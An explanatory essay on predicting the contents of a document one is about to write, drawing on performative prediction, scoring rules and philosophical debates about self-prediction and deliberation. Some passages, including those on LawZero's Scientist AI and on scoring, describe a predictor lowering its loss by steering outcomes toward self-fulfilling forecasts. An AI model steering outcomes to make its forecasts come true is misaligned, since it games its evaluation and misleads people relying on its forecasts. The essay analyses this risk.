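# Predicting the contents of a document one is about to write

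## What changes when the forecaster is also the author

A forecast of a document is a claim about what an unwritten text will contain, such as which option a report will recommend, how many pages a plan will run to, or whether a program will pass its tests. Usually one party forecasts and another writes. When the same party does both, the forecast has a self-authored target, and it is no longer obvious whether the forecaster is discovering what the document will contain or deciding it. This is a limiting case of an older problem, that of forecasts that change what they describe. Economists have argued over such forecasts since the 1920s, and machine-learning researchers now study them as "performative predictions".

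On Monday, a manager asks an AI system how likely it is that Friday's report on a factory will recommend closing the plant, and the system answers with a probability, q. If a consultant writes the report without seeing q, the system can base its answer on the consultant's past reports and the factory's accounts, and the answer can be judged like a weather forecast because it doesn't affect the outcome. If the consultant reads q on Monday afternoon, a high number may make closure feel like the expected conclusion, or it may push a stubborn consultant the other way. In the third case, the system itself writes the report on Friday, with Monday's answer on file.

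*Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), borrows the terms "private" and "public" prediction from the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (1954). A private prediction cannot affect the event it predicts, while a public one can. The forecast is private if the consultant never sees q and public if the consultant reads it. A forecast of one's own document is an extreme case of a public prediction, because the forecaster both reads the forecast and determines the outcome.

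### Response functions and fixed points

A response function f gives, for each forecast q that the system could issue, the probability f(q) that the report then recommends closure. For the private forecast, f is constant, say f(q) = 0.3, but for the public one, which the consultant reads, it depends on q. If f(q) = 0.2 + 0.5q, a forecast of 0.3 leads to a true probability of 0.35 and a forecast of 0.9 leads to 0.65, so both are wrong. Only a forecast of 0.4 is correct, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. A forecast for which f(q) = q is called a fixed point.

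The response function must include only what the forecast causes, not what the forecast reveals about the evidence behind it. If the system has read the factory's accounts, a forecast of 0.9 is evidence that the accounts look bad, and bad accounts lead to closure whether or not anybody reads the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) therefore defines a forecast F of an outcome Y as correct when F = P(Y | do(F)). Here do(F) is an intervention that sets the forecast from outside, so that it carries no information about what would normally have produced it. This matters more than usual when the forecaster is also the author. According to *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026), setting a report differs from observing it only when the predictor also models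 the process that generates its own reports. An author who forecasts its own writing has every reason to model that process.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasts necessarily invalidate themselves by influencing the economy. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the argument by plotting f(q) against q inside a square. The curve starts at or above the diagonal on the left edge and ends at or below it on the right edge. Unless the curve jumps, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast equals the outcome.

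Jumps do occur, at least in stylised cases. Boeken and colleagues imagine policy makers who impose social distancing exactly when the forecast probability of many Covid-19 infections exceeds one half. Distancing prevents the infections, and without it they happen, so every forecast from 0 to 1 is wrong. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible however forecasts influence events, but it uses a different standard of accuracy, called outcome indistinguishability. Roughly, this requires that a chosen set of statistical tests cannot distinguish real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random according to the forecasts. That is weaker than requiring each forecast to be a fixed point, and Perdomo adds that the forecasts which meet it are often undesirable.

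There can also be too many fixed points. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The response function in the example has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Any of these would be a correct forecast, and the forecaster cannot choose between them by studying the bank further. Heitzig concludes that picking one is already an act, and that the question put to the forecaster gives no grounds for choosing it.

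When the system writes the report itself, f depends on how the system treats Monday's number on Friday. Here are four ways it could do so.

| What the author does on Friday | f(q) | Forecasts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends closure regardless of its forecast | 1 for every q | 1 only |
| Recommends closure with exactly the probability it forecast | q | every number from 0 to 1 |
| Recommends the option it forecast as likelier | 1 if q is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 and 1 |
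| Recommends the option it forecast as less likely | 0 if q is at least 0.5, otherwise 1 | none |

An author that follows its own forecast has f(q) = q, which makes forecasting look like choosing. For example, a system can draw a random number between 0 and 1 on Friday and recommend closure if the draw falls below q. But authorship alone does not produce f(q) = q. A system that recommends closure whenever a plant loses money, whatever it forecast on Monday, has a constant response function, and it can mispredict its own Friday report just as it could mispredict the consultant's.

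Other work has examined cases like the contrary author's. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), researchers ask a prediction machine what a man called Bob will do once he has seen its prediction, which he is determined to prove false. The essay adds that Bob could also be the predictor, a man who is very good at foretelling his own acts and inclined to do the opposite of what he foretells. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) formally describes a similar case, in which a machine asks an oracle whether its own probability of printing a 1 is above one half and then prints the opposite of the answer. Either definite answer would make itself false, so the only consistent outcome is that the machine prints a 1 with probability exactly one half. The contrary author of the factory report can therefore make a correct forecast only if a forecast of 0.5 would lead it to toss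 a fair coin.

### Grading the forecast

A proper scoring rule grades probabilities so that a forecaster gets its best expected score by stating its true belief. Log loss is one such rule, and the one that matters most for language models because, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, it is the same quantity as the cross-entropy loss on which developers train them. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.7 for closure gives a loss of 0.36 if the report recommends closure and 1.20 if it does not. If the system believes there is a 0.7 probability that the consultant who never sees the forecast will recommend closure, the expected loss from forecasting 0.7 is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20, or about 0.61. Exaggerating to 0.9 raises the expected loss to 0.76.

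The 0.61 is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how spread out its probability distribution is, and honesty does not lower it any further. Entropy is 0.69 for a fifty-fifty event, 0.33 for an event with probability 0.9, and zero when one outcome is certain.

All this assumes that neither the forecaster nor the party who pays for the forecast can influence the event. Most of the literature leaves this assumption unstated, but Boeken and colleagues found it stated explicitly in a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. The private forecast satisfies the assumption. A forecast that the consultant reads does not, and a forecast by the author is even further from satisfying it. Without the assumption, a forecaster can lower its loss in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means fitting the forecast to existing conditions, while steering means changing the conditions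 so that a forecast fits them more easily. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil, who can forecast the World Cup accurately by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game.

The research organisation LawZero is trying to build an AI that only predicts. Designers of such systems care about this subject mainly because a forecast can steer its own outcome. They hope that a system which only reports probabilities will have no aims of its own. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues write in *The Scientist AI* that an estimator which ignores the effect of its own estimates risks systematic error, while one that accounts for this effect may have an incentive to choose self-fulfilling estimates. If the system also writes the documents it forecasts, no consultant exercises independent judgement between the estimate and the outcome.

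### Forecast first, or forecast as document

So far the system has produced a number on Monday and a text on Friday. These are separate outputs that may not agree, and anyone who keeps both can compare them.

A language model can also write a document directly from its own forecasts. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program picks one token using those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose the text has reached "we recommend", and the model gives 0.7 to "closing" and 0.3 to "keeping". If the program draws at random in those proportions, the report recommends closure seven times in ten. Here f(q) = q holds by construction, and no author has to remember Monday's number or keep to it. If the program always takes the most likely token instead, the report recommends closure every time. The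 0.7 was then wrong about this report, though it may have been right about the human reports the model learned from. A model's probabilities can therefore be judged against either the text people would have written or the text the model is about to produce.

The second set-up is hard to rule out by building a different kind of predictor. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system that estimates the probability that statements are true. They argue that one can in principle recover ordinary next-token probabilities from it by asking, for each token, for the probability of the statement that the text's continuation begins with that token. They have not tested this on a trained system. Fornasiere and colleagues add that text sampled from the statistics of human language often imitates goal-directed behaviour, because the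 humans who wrote the originals had goals.

A forum post, *a case for llms as self predictors*, argues that a language model's tokens are claims about which world is most coherent given the text so far, and that they are also actions once software carries out their consequences. The post acknowledges that it lacks a full mathematical model of such a predictor, so it is better read as a proposal for how to describe these systems than as a finding about them.

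### What the author settles alone

An author fully controls some features of a report, such as its wording, length and recommendation. A system that forecasts a report of under ten pages can make the forecast true by stopping at nine. Other features also depend on the world. If a system forecasts that a program it is about to write will pass its tests, a confident forecast might lead it to spend more time on the code, but the tests can still fail. The response function, which gives the probability of passing for each forecast q, might rise only from 0.5 at q = 0 to 0.7 at q = 1. It then has a single fixed point, at 0.625, which the author has to find out.

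A prediction about what a report will say can look almost the same as a prediction about the world. The author can make "The report will state that closure saves four million a year" true by typing the claim, but has no such control over "Closure will save four million a year". An author who confuses the two will overestimate its forecasting ability.

*a case for llms as self predictors* first defines actions as beliefs that become more likely to be true when the predictor holds them, such as "I grab that glass of water". This definition is too broad, because "I will be hydrated" can also fit it, even though hydration is a consequence of drinking and not something one does. The post therefore counts only a subset of these self-fulfilling beliefs as actions.

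One can also separate the two by forecasting conditionally. In the Covid-19 example, Boeken and colleagues show that a forecast of infections with distancing and another without it can both be correct, although no unconditional forecast could be. The forecast affects infections only through the policy, so it has no effect once the policy is held fixed. In the factory example, estimating the probability that costs fall if the report recommends closure is likewise an ordinary forecasting problem, as long as Monday's number affects costs only through the recommendation.

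### Three readings of "prediction collapses into choice"

The claim that forecasting one's own document amounts to choosing what it will say can mean several things, and an argument for one of them may not support the others.

It can be the claim that the author can make any forecast true. This is plausible for Friday's recommendation but false for the tests. Even when the outcome depends only on the author, the author needs to be disposed to follow the forecast, and Bob is not.

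Let f(q) be the probability that an event happens once the author has given it a forecast of q. If f(q) = q for every q, every forecast is correct, so requiring a correct forecast doesn't rule any out. The forecasts still differ in expected score, since a forecast of 0.5 has an expected log loss of 0.69 and a forecast of 1 has an expected log loss of zero.

The claim can also mean that, before the report is written, there is no fact for a forecast to match. This is the boldest reading, and the power claim does not support it. Suppose the system is able to write either recommendation, and a colleague who has read its last forty reports is confident it will recommend closure and turns out to be right. If there was already a fact on Monday that made the colleague right, then anyone who denies that the system could have known it too must explain why deliberating about the report would keep the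 system from knowing what the colleague could know.

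## Philosophical arguments about predicting one's own act

A colleague who writes on Monday that Friday's report will recommend closure is estimating, but the report's author can write the same sentence to express an intention. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this difference in *Intention* (1957) with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man buys margarine. If the detective wrote "butter", his record is wrong and he should correct it. If the man's list has "butter" on it, the mistake may be in what he bought, and changing the list to "margarine" would not fix that.

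A forecast of one's own document can be an estimate or a statement of intention. Suppose an author states on Monday that a report will run to under ten pages, and on Friday it runs to fourteen. If the statement was an estimate, it was wrong because the author misjudged how much there was to write. If it was an intention, it may have been sensible, and the author wrote too much. Neither the wording nor the page count shows which it was. Anscombe and the philosophers who followed her wrote about acts in general, so applying their arguments to this example extends what they said.

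Asking for the author's reasons helps a little in telling whether it is estimating what it will write or stating an intention. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, quote Anscombe's view that reasons for an intention concern what would be good to bring about rather than what is likely to happen. An author that cites its last forty reports is estimating. One that cites the plant's losses could be doing either, because losses are a reason to close a plant and also, given the author's habits, evidence that it will recommend closing this one.

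### Believing whatever one likes about the next act

The philosopher David Velleman argued in 1989 that people have an unusual liberty, which he called epistemic freedom, in what they believe about their own acts. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, quote the decision theorist James Joyce's summary of the idea. Suppose a person is sure that believing she will do something would make her do it, and that believing she won't would stop her. She may then believe either, whatever other evidence she has, because adopting either belief creates evidence for it.

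An author has this freedom if it recommends whichever option it forecast as likelier. It could be certain that it will recommend closure, or certain that it will not, and turn out to be right on Friday either way, even if its last forty reports all recommended closure. An author that always recommends closing loss-making plants does not have this freedom, and neither does the contrary Bob.

The colleague's evidence still counts even where the author has this freedom. Liu and Price imagine a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Landing face up makes either sentence true, but someone who knows the coin is weighted can still predict the result before the toss. Similarly, a colleague may be able to predict which self-fulfilling belief the author will adopt.

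The philosopher Rae Langton objected that forming beliefs like this takes a leap of faith, since the evidence comes only afterwards. Marušić and Schwenkler answer that the usual demand for evidence doesn't apply to a question the believer will settle by reasoning. Their answer seems right for an author choosing between two recommendations it could equally well write, but it is much less convincing when the author has often failed to do what it decided.

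### Deliberation crowds out prediction

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends a sharper separation between deciding and predicting. He argues that a person should not predict what she will decide while she is still deciding, a view that he and Wolfgang Spohn, another philosopher of decision theory, had defended in earlier decades. The dispute is about option credences, the probabilities that a person assigns to acts while still deciding whether to do them.

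Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak version of the thesis from a strong one. On the weak version, a person who is choosing doesn't give any of her options a probability of zero or one. On the strong version, she gives them no probabilities at all. Levi adjusts the weak version slightly to require only that every option remain a serious possibility for her. Few people would dispute this, since an author who is already certain of recommending closure has little left to decide. The strong version is more surprising, because it implies that a colleague who has read the author's files may give a probability of 0.9 that the author will recommend closure, while the author herself can't give one, even with the same files.

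The thesis covers only the choice a person is making now. Levi accepts that people can assign probabilities to their choices at other times, just as they can to other people's choices. If the author puts off choosing its recommendation until Friday, on Monday it can forecast its own report much as it would forecast the consultant's. But if the manager's question makes the author start deciding on Monday, the thesis applies then.

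### Betting on one's own act

The main argument for the strong thesis is about bets. A standard way to measure how strongly someone believes something is to find the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it. Suppose a bet pays 200 if it rains tomorrow, and someone would buy or sell it at 90. Their betting rate is 90/200, so their probability of rain is 0.45. Doubling both amounts would give the same probability, since it depends only on their ratio.

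Spohn pointed out in 1977 that bets on one's own acts don't work this way, and Rabinowicz gives a numerical example, adapted here to the factory. The author would rather keep the plant open, but would recommend closure for a net gain of more than 4. Someone offers it a bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if the report recommends closure. The net gain is 5, so the author buys the bet and recommends closure. If the bet instead costs 4 and pays 6, the net gain is only 2, so the author declines it and recommends keeping the plant open. The ratio of price to payout is two thirds in both cases, so the author would accept both bets or neither if its betting reflected a probability of closure. Its betting instead reflects how much money it takes to change its recommendation.

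Rabinowicz objects that the author will buy the first bet only if it is sure that it would then recommend closure. An author with doubts might worry that it would pay 10 and keep the plant open anyway. But the weak thesis forbids being sure of one's own coming choice, so the argument for the strong thesis would depend on denying the weak one. He therefore rebuilds the argument on a weaker assumption, that the author thinks it likely, but not certain, that it would make the recommendation that wins the bet. Offering the bet then raises the author's probability of closure, and a bet can't measure a probability that the offer itself changes.

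In this form, the argument would also rule out probabilities for later choices, but Levi accepts that people have them. A large bet on what the author will recommend next year would change what it expects to recommend then. One can protect these probabilities by imagining that the author forgets the bet immediately after making it, so that the bet can't influence the later choice. This doesn't work for a choice the author is making now, because it has no time to forget.

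Levi treats the bet and the act as one decision. Suppose the author prefers closure this time, by 4, and the bet costs 10 and pays back 10 if the report recommends closure.

| What the author does | Value to the author |
|---|---|
| Buys the bet and recommends closure | 4 − 10 + 10 = 4 |
| Declines the bet and recommends closure | 4 |
| Buys the bet and keeps the plant open | −10 |
| Declines the bet and keeps the plant open | 0 |

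The author can buy the bet and then recommend closure without losing anything, so it should be willing to pay the full 10 for a payout of 10. Its betting rate for closure is therefore 1. If betting rates are probabilities, the author is certain to take the better option, and by the weak thesis the worse option was never available to it. Rules of rational choice would then have nothing to forbid, because every bad option would already be unavailable before anyone applied them. Levi gives up option credences to avoid this result.

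Rabinowicz replies that being ready to take a bet together with an act is not the same as being ready to take the bet on its own. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be glad to swerve and accelerate, but he won't accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Levi answers that the author can have no such doubts, since the example assumes that the author can choose the act and the bet together. In his view, someone who considers the bet on its own is no longer deliberating about the act, and he never denied that such a person can predict it.

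Rabinowicz and Levi now agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Rabinowicz concedes that betting rates can't measure option credences, and concludes that a person's degrees of belief can differ from their betting rates. Joyce also thinks that option credences are hard to measure but perfectly coherent. Levi says his argument shows only that option credences can't also serve as betting rates, and that a person could have idle ones that don't. The remaining disagreement is about whether a probability that no ordinary bet can reveal still counts as a probability. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey defined degrees of belief by the gambles a person would choose. Such a probability doesn't count in his model, and Liu and Price show that the model has no place for option credences.

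For forecasting, Rabinowicz and Joyce have the better case. A thermometer that warms a small sample gives a false reading, but the sample had a temperature before the thermometer went in. Similarly, forty past reports support some probability of closure whether or not anyone offers the author a bet.

Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could in principle measure the credence without disturbing it. The author commits to a bet at a fixed price before knowing whether it will have to buy or sell, so it gains no motive to recommend closure or to avoid doing so. If the price is 90 and the payout is 200, an author whose probability of closure is 0.6 expects to gain 30 as a buyer and lose 30 as a seller. If it judges the commitment by the worse of these expected results, it refuses. It would accept only if its probability were exactly 0.45, which makes both expected results zero. Rabinowicz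 admits that people rarely know so little about which side they will be on, and that other rules for choosing under uncertainty give different results.

Scoring a forecast raises the same problem as betting on it, because an author that cares about its score has an added reason to recommend whatever it earlier said it was likely to recommend.

### What an option credence could be for

Spohn also argued, more simply, that a person chooses the act she likes best, however probable it is, so the act's probability contributes nothing to the choice and there is no point in ascribing that probability to her. Levi agrees, and calls such probabilities a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

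This is persuasive as a claim about reasons. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, asks readers to imagine lying in bed and judging that they will probably stay there. That judgement is no reason to stay. It can't sensibly be a reason to get up either, because anyone it persuaded to get up would have to lower the probability of staying, and would then lose her reason for getting up. Joyce rejects the crowding-out thesis, but he also calls it a fallacy to reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this".

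A credence may still have uses other than supplying a reason. Rabinowicz points out that people often have a well-founded probability for an option before they start deliberating. Starting to deliberate gives them no evidence against it, so Spohn would need to show that keeping it does harm. Keeping it might save effort, because an option that looks both unattractive and unlikely deserves less thought. Option credences also help to explain why some decisions are unstable. Suppose a man believes that Death is good at predicting which of two places he will go to and will be waiting for him there. The more he leans towards one place, the more likely he thinks it is that Death is there, which pushes him towards the other. According to Rabinowicz, Spohn answered that this use of such cases mistakes decision theory for a theory of how deliberation unfolds.

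Joyce does want such a theory. In his account, quoted by Liu and Price, a deliberating person's confidence that she will decide on an act rises and falls with how good the act looks, and she has decided once she is certain. While deliberating, she may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do, such as her track record, which Joyce calls evidential autonomy. On this view, a forecast of 0.7 for closure could be a half-formed intention. A manager who received it would want to know whether it was an intention or an estimate, because an intention might go to 0 or 1 by the evening without the author learning anything new about the plant.

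Liu and Price add the qualification that a prediction someone remembers making can be a reason to act on it, for instance if she wants to prove herself right. Her reason is then that she made the prediction, whatever her present credence. An author with Monday's number on file may have such a reason, because it wants to look consistent or because the manager has started talks with a buyer based on the forecast. Spohn's point about credences in the author's head therefore doesn't extend to forecasts that the author has handed over.

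### Missing probabilities and transparency

Alan Hájek, a philosopher of probability, objected in 2016 that the strong thesis leaves gaps in a person's beliefs. Liu and Price (2019) quote his main objections in *Heart of DARCness*. On this thesis, a person may have a probability for ordering red wine tonight, lose it when she starts to deliberate, and regain one when she has decided. Standard Bayesian theory allows probabilities to change only through learning, but she loses hers without learning anything. The thesis also rules out probabilities for some events that depend on the person's choice. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going, he can't have one for her worrying either.

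He also finds it odd to let onlookers predict a choice but not the chooser, who has better evidence. The chooser knows most of what the onlookers know and can also observe her own inclinations. Experiments can test whether people predict themselves better than others predict them. In another of his cases, someone studies an anonymous agent's situation, predicts what the agent will do, and then discovers that she is the agent. The factory author could be in this position if someone showed it forty unsigned reports, asked it to predict the next one, and then revealed that it had written them all. It is hard to see why learning this should make the author abandon its forecast.

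Liu and Price reply that such gaps in confidence are ordinary. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, but she found new evidence over lunch and is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to report her confidence as 75% now, and there is no new number to report yet. They suggest that someone deliberating about what to do is also still updating.

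The comparison with Marple is only a partial explanation. Marple has new evidence, whereas an author who is starting to decide on a recommendation may have none, and a quicker thinker would have shorter gaps. So they look for a deeper explanation, and find it in what the philosopher Richard Moran calls transparency. A person who is asked whether she believes it is raining looks out of the window rather than examining her own mind, and in deciding whether it is raining she also finds out what she believes. Similarly, a person who asks herself what she is going to do normally answers by working out what to do.

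Their example is a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner can sensibly ask whether he wants toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. But if she asks both whether he wants toast today and whether he expects to order it today, the second question repeats the first. Similarly, if a manager asks what a report will recommend while its author is still weighing the options, the author either decides or says it hasn't decided yet.

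Liu and Price accept that much of the dispute depends on the meanings of "credence" and "agent". A phone assistant with access to a guest's past orders could assign a probability to his ordering toast while he is still deciding. Liu and Price would not count the phone as part of the agent, since it isn't responsible for his decision, but they don't object to people who define agents more broadly. The definition matters in practice for software, because a company could run one copy of a system to write the report and another to forecast it, and the forecasting copy would not be deliberating about anything.

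Transparency explains well why a question about one's act tends to become a question about what to do, but it doesn't show that the question can't be answered with a prediction. Rabinowicz quotes the philosopher Howard Sobel, who remarks that someone who is interrupted while deliberating and asked what she will do can switch to wondering about it, and finds that she already has an opinion. Similarly, the author whose recommendation a colleague correctly predicted on Monday could have set the decision aside for a moment and used the same forty reports to make the same prediction, though it couldn't have let those reports settle what it ought to recommend.

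### Acts that are hard to carry out

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, thinks that Hájek's examples, such as choosing wine or toast, hide the real problem because they are easy to follow through on. The problem appears when a person decides to do something difficult. She imagines someone who has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions and is thinking of running a marathon. In a second version, the runner is reliable but has a 30% chance of winning a starting place in a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both runners, but the two should not view their own prospects in the same way, because a runner controls whether she keeps to her training but not whether she wins a lottery. A person who treats her own likely backsliding like an unlucky draw is mistaken about what she controls, and may bring about the failure she predicts.

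Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out. A smoker who wants to quit should know how often people fail, since otherwise she may try it alone in a stressful month. She should use the failure rate to plan her attempt, but it shouldn't settle whether she tries. It is less clear how likely she should think she is to succeed. Vavova suggests that an agent might be entitled to somewhat more confidence than the statistics support, or might treat statistics about her own choices as weaker evidence than lottery odds. She doesn't develop either idea formally, and the first would allow writers to be systematically optimistic about their own deadlines.

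Marušić and Schwenkler also use the example of a marathon, in which a runner has an 80% chance of getting a place and an 80% chance of running if she gets one. She can sensibly decide to run if she gets a place, but she cannot sensibly decide to run if she runs. Her plan can depend on whether her ankle is injured on the day, which would give her a reason to stay at home, but not on whether she wants to sleep in, which would not. If she combined her decision with the bookmaker's figure, she would have to think "I will run the marathon, though there is a 20% chance that I won't." Marušić and Schwenkler regard this view of the future as incoherent, and they think the right response to the difficulty is to train harder and be resolute.

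They don't claim that resolve gives her knowledge. Someone who does a long calculation correctly but often makes slips in such calculations doesn't know the answer, even though she got it right. The runner's 20% likewise prevents her from knowing that she will run. If an author decides to keep the report under ten pages and has overrun one such limit in five, it has good reason to outline nine pages and stick to them. But if the manager has a ten-page slot in a board pack, she also needs the overrun rate. The author's most useful answer is "I plan to keep it under ten, and I overrun about one time in five", though this may not fit well with Marušić and Schwenkler's account.

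### Self-prediction as self-management

Marušić has argued elsewhere that people evade responsibility when they predict what they should be deciding. White gives an example that fits this charge. A friend comes into money and, when asked what he will do with it, says he will probably gamble it away. He agrees that saving it would be better but insists that he is only predicting.

In other cases, predicting one's own behavior seems responsible. Someone who is usually cruel to her mother on the telephone may do better to email her on Mother's Day than to call. As White observes, the arguments of Spohn and Levi don't apply to this case, because she is deciding whether to call and predicting what she would say later. She isn't denying responsibility for her words by thinking that a resolution she makes now won't reliably control what she says on the phone.

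Expected value alone doesn't separate good uses of self-prediction from bad ones. White describes Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets and reasons that, since he will eventually betray his friend's confidence, he may as well do it today and impress the popular crowd. Similarly, a dieter reasons that he won't keep to his diet for long, so he might as well eat the pizza. Both may predict their behavior accurately and calculate the expected value correctly. But Pierre uses his fault as an excuse to take what he wanted anyway, whereas the woman who sends an email is trying to limit the harm her fault would do. White proposes a constraint that would rule out using a predicted lapse to pursue interests one would otherwise have to set aside.

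Authors face similar choices. An author prone to inserting unchecked figures can reasonably leave out a table or ask somebody to verify it. But an author is behaving like Pierre if it reasons that it needn't interview workers because it usually ends up neglecting their side of the argument. Its prediction that the report will be one-sided may well come true, but that doesn't excuse the author.

### A report as thousands of small choices

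The philosophers' examples mostly concern one act at a time, such as running a race or ordering toast, and none of them extends the argument to a text as long as a twenty-page report, which may contain eight thousand words. The author of such a report deliberates about the recommendation, the order of the sections and some of the sentences, but not about most of the commas or how often "however" appears, and nobody decides to make a typo. The case for the crowding-out thesis covers only options that a person is currently weighing, so the author can predict from earlier drafts that there will be six typos while still deciding whether to recommend closure. If there are nine, the prediction was wrong, as the detective's record would have been. Each typo is also a mistake in the writing, like the margarine, because the author meant to write a different word.

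The typos are predictable because the author doesn't attend to them, even though it could. If somebody offers it a bet that pays for ten or more typos, it will probably make ten. Merely asking about a habit can also turn it into a decision, so a forecaster who wants to know an author's habits has to be careful about asking. If the manager asks how many typos to expect, the author may decide to proofread, and if she asks about sentence length, it may start counting words.

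Some features of a report depend on its recommendation, which makes them harder to forecast separately from it. Suppose the author's reports run over ten pages 80% of the time when they recommend closure and 20% of the time when they don't. If the author forecasts a long report with probability 0.62, the manager can calculate the author's probability of recommending closure, which is (0.62 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.7. Rabinowicz gives the general formula and notes that Spohn and Levi accept its consequence that someone who has no probabilities for her options has none for anything that depends on them. On their view, the author can't forecast the length while it is choosing the recommendation. It can still give the likely length for each recommendation, and it can predict the number of typos if that is about the same either way.

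What an author can predict about its own text also depends on timing. While drafting the first page, it can predict the phrasing of the last page as a later choice. When it reaches the last page and starts weighing phrases, the wording becomes a current option, and by then the earlier pages have ruled out most of the alternatives. The author can thus forecast a great deal about its report while still deciding the main point. A forecast of every word would already contain the full text, and Karl Popper and Alvin Goldman asked whether such a forecast is logically possible.

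## Logical limits on knowing a text before it is written

Nobody can anticipate today what people will know only tomorrow, because anyone who did would already know it today. The philosopher Karl Popper used this argument in his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* to deny that anyone can predict the course of history, which depends heavily on the growth of knowledge. According to Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he thought the argument was sound but accepted that it fell short of a logical proof. He also claimed to have a proof, which he didn't publish until 1982, that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results by scientific methods. This has to mean that a machine can't predict all of its results, since a program that prints the same line every Friday can predict that line.

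In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated Popper's argument with a conversation set in the Stone Age. A man predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. When his companion asks what a wheel is, he describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle. By describing the wheel, he has already invented it, so nobody will invent it in the next ten years.

A complete forecast of the factory report would have the same effect. If the system writes down on Monday every word of Friday's report, it has already written the report and only has to copy it out on Friday. Popper's argument therefore implies only that an author can't have a complete forecast while the writing is still to be done, not that such a forecast is impossible.

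An author can know a summary of a text before writing it, because very many texts fit the same summary. An author who knows that Friday's report will recommend closure still has nearly all of it to write. A forecast that gives closure a probability of 0.7 determines even less of the text.

Popper's critics make a similar point about history. An article on Mises Wire mentions the replies that people at the start of the twentieth century foresaw television without knowing how to build a set, and that people in the future will still know much of what people know now. An author can likewise foresee the outline of a report and the exact wording of any standard paragraph that it copies into every report. It can't foresee a figure that the auditors will release on Thursday, but neither can anyone else, so that limit has nothing to do with authorship.

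If the software that writes a report is deterministic and its inputs stay the same, the company can run a copy on Monday and read Friday's report four days early. This forecast is complete and correct, but making it requires writing the report. The physicist Seth Lloyd has argued that people generally can't find out what they will decide by any method simpler than deciding. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, replies that the amount of computation isn't the main obstacle, because however easy a decision was to simulate, the person deciding could look at the result and do something else.

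### When the author reads the forecast

Oldenquist (1967), in *Self-Prediction*, sets out an argument that an author can never finish such a forecast. Suppose the plant's losses and the author's habits are enough to make the author recommend closure. To know that they are enough, the author must know that nothing will change its recommendation, but its own forecast of closure might. So it works out what effect the forecast will have. But it might react to that answer too, so it has to work out the effect of the answer, and so on without end.

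How much this regress matters depends on the response function. With the consultant's function, f(q) = 0.2 + 0.5q, a forecaster that starts at 0.3 and keeps correcting itself gets 0.35, 0.375 and 0.3875, which converge to the fixed point, 0.4. A forecaster that knows the function can solve for 0.4 directly. An author whose response function is constant can ignore the whole series, because the forecast does not change what they write. The regress rules out a correct forecast only if there is no fixed point. Oldenquist also limits the argument to forecasts that claim to account for every relevant cause, so it does not rule out a forecast that is only likely to be right.

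Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, calls people "contrapredictive" if proving a forecast wrong matters more to them than any difference between their options. For such a person there may be no fixed point. Suppose an author values recommending closure of a plant at 4, recommending that it stay open at 0, and proving a forecast wrong at 5. If the forecast is closure, recommending closure is worth 4 and recommending that the plant stay open is worth 5, so the author recommends keeping it open. If the forecast is that the author will recommend keeping the plant open, recommending closure is worth 4 + 5 = 9, so the author recommends closure. Either definite forecast therefore turns out false. If proving a forecast wrong is worth only 3, the author recommends closure in both cases, and a forecast of closure is correct.

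Scriven's proof holds even if nobody announces the forecast. It assumes that the chooser knows everything the predictor knows and has time to work out what follows. If that information implied that the chooser would recommend closure, the chooser would see this and recommend keeping the plant open, so some of the information would have to be false. True information that both share therefore can't imply any particular choice. Scriven took this to show an essential unpredictability in human behaviour, but the result depends on the chooser knowing as much as the predictor. A colleague who has noticed a habit that the author hasn't may still predict the author's choice correctly, but an author forecasting its own report can't have that advantage.

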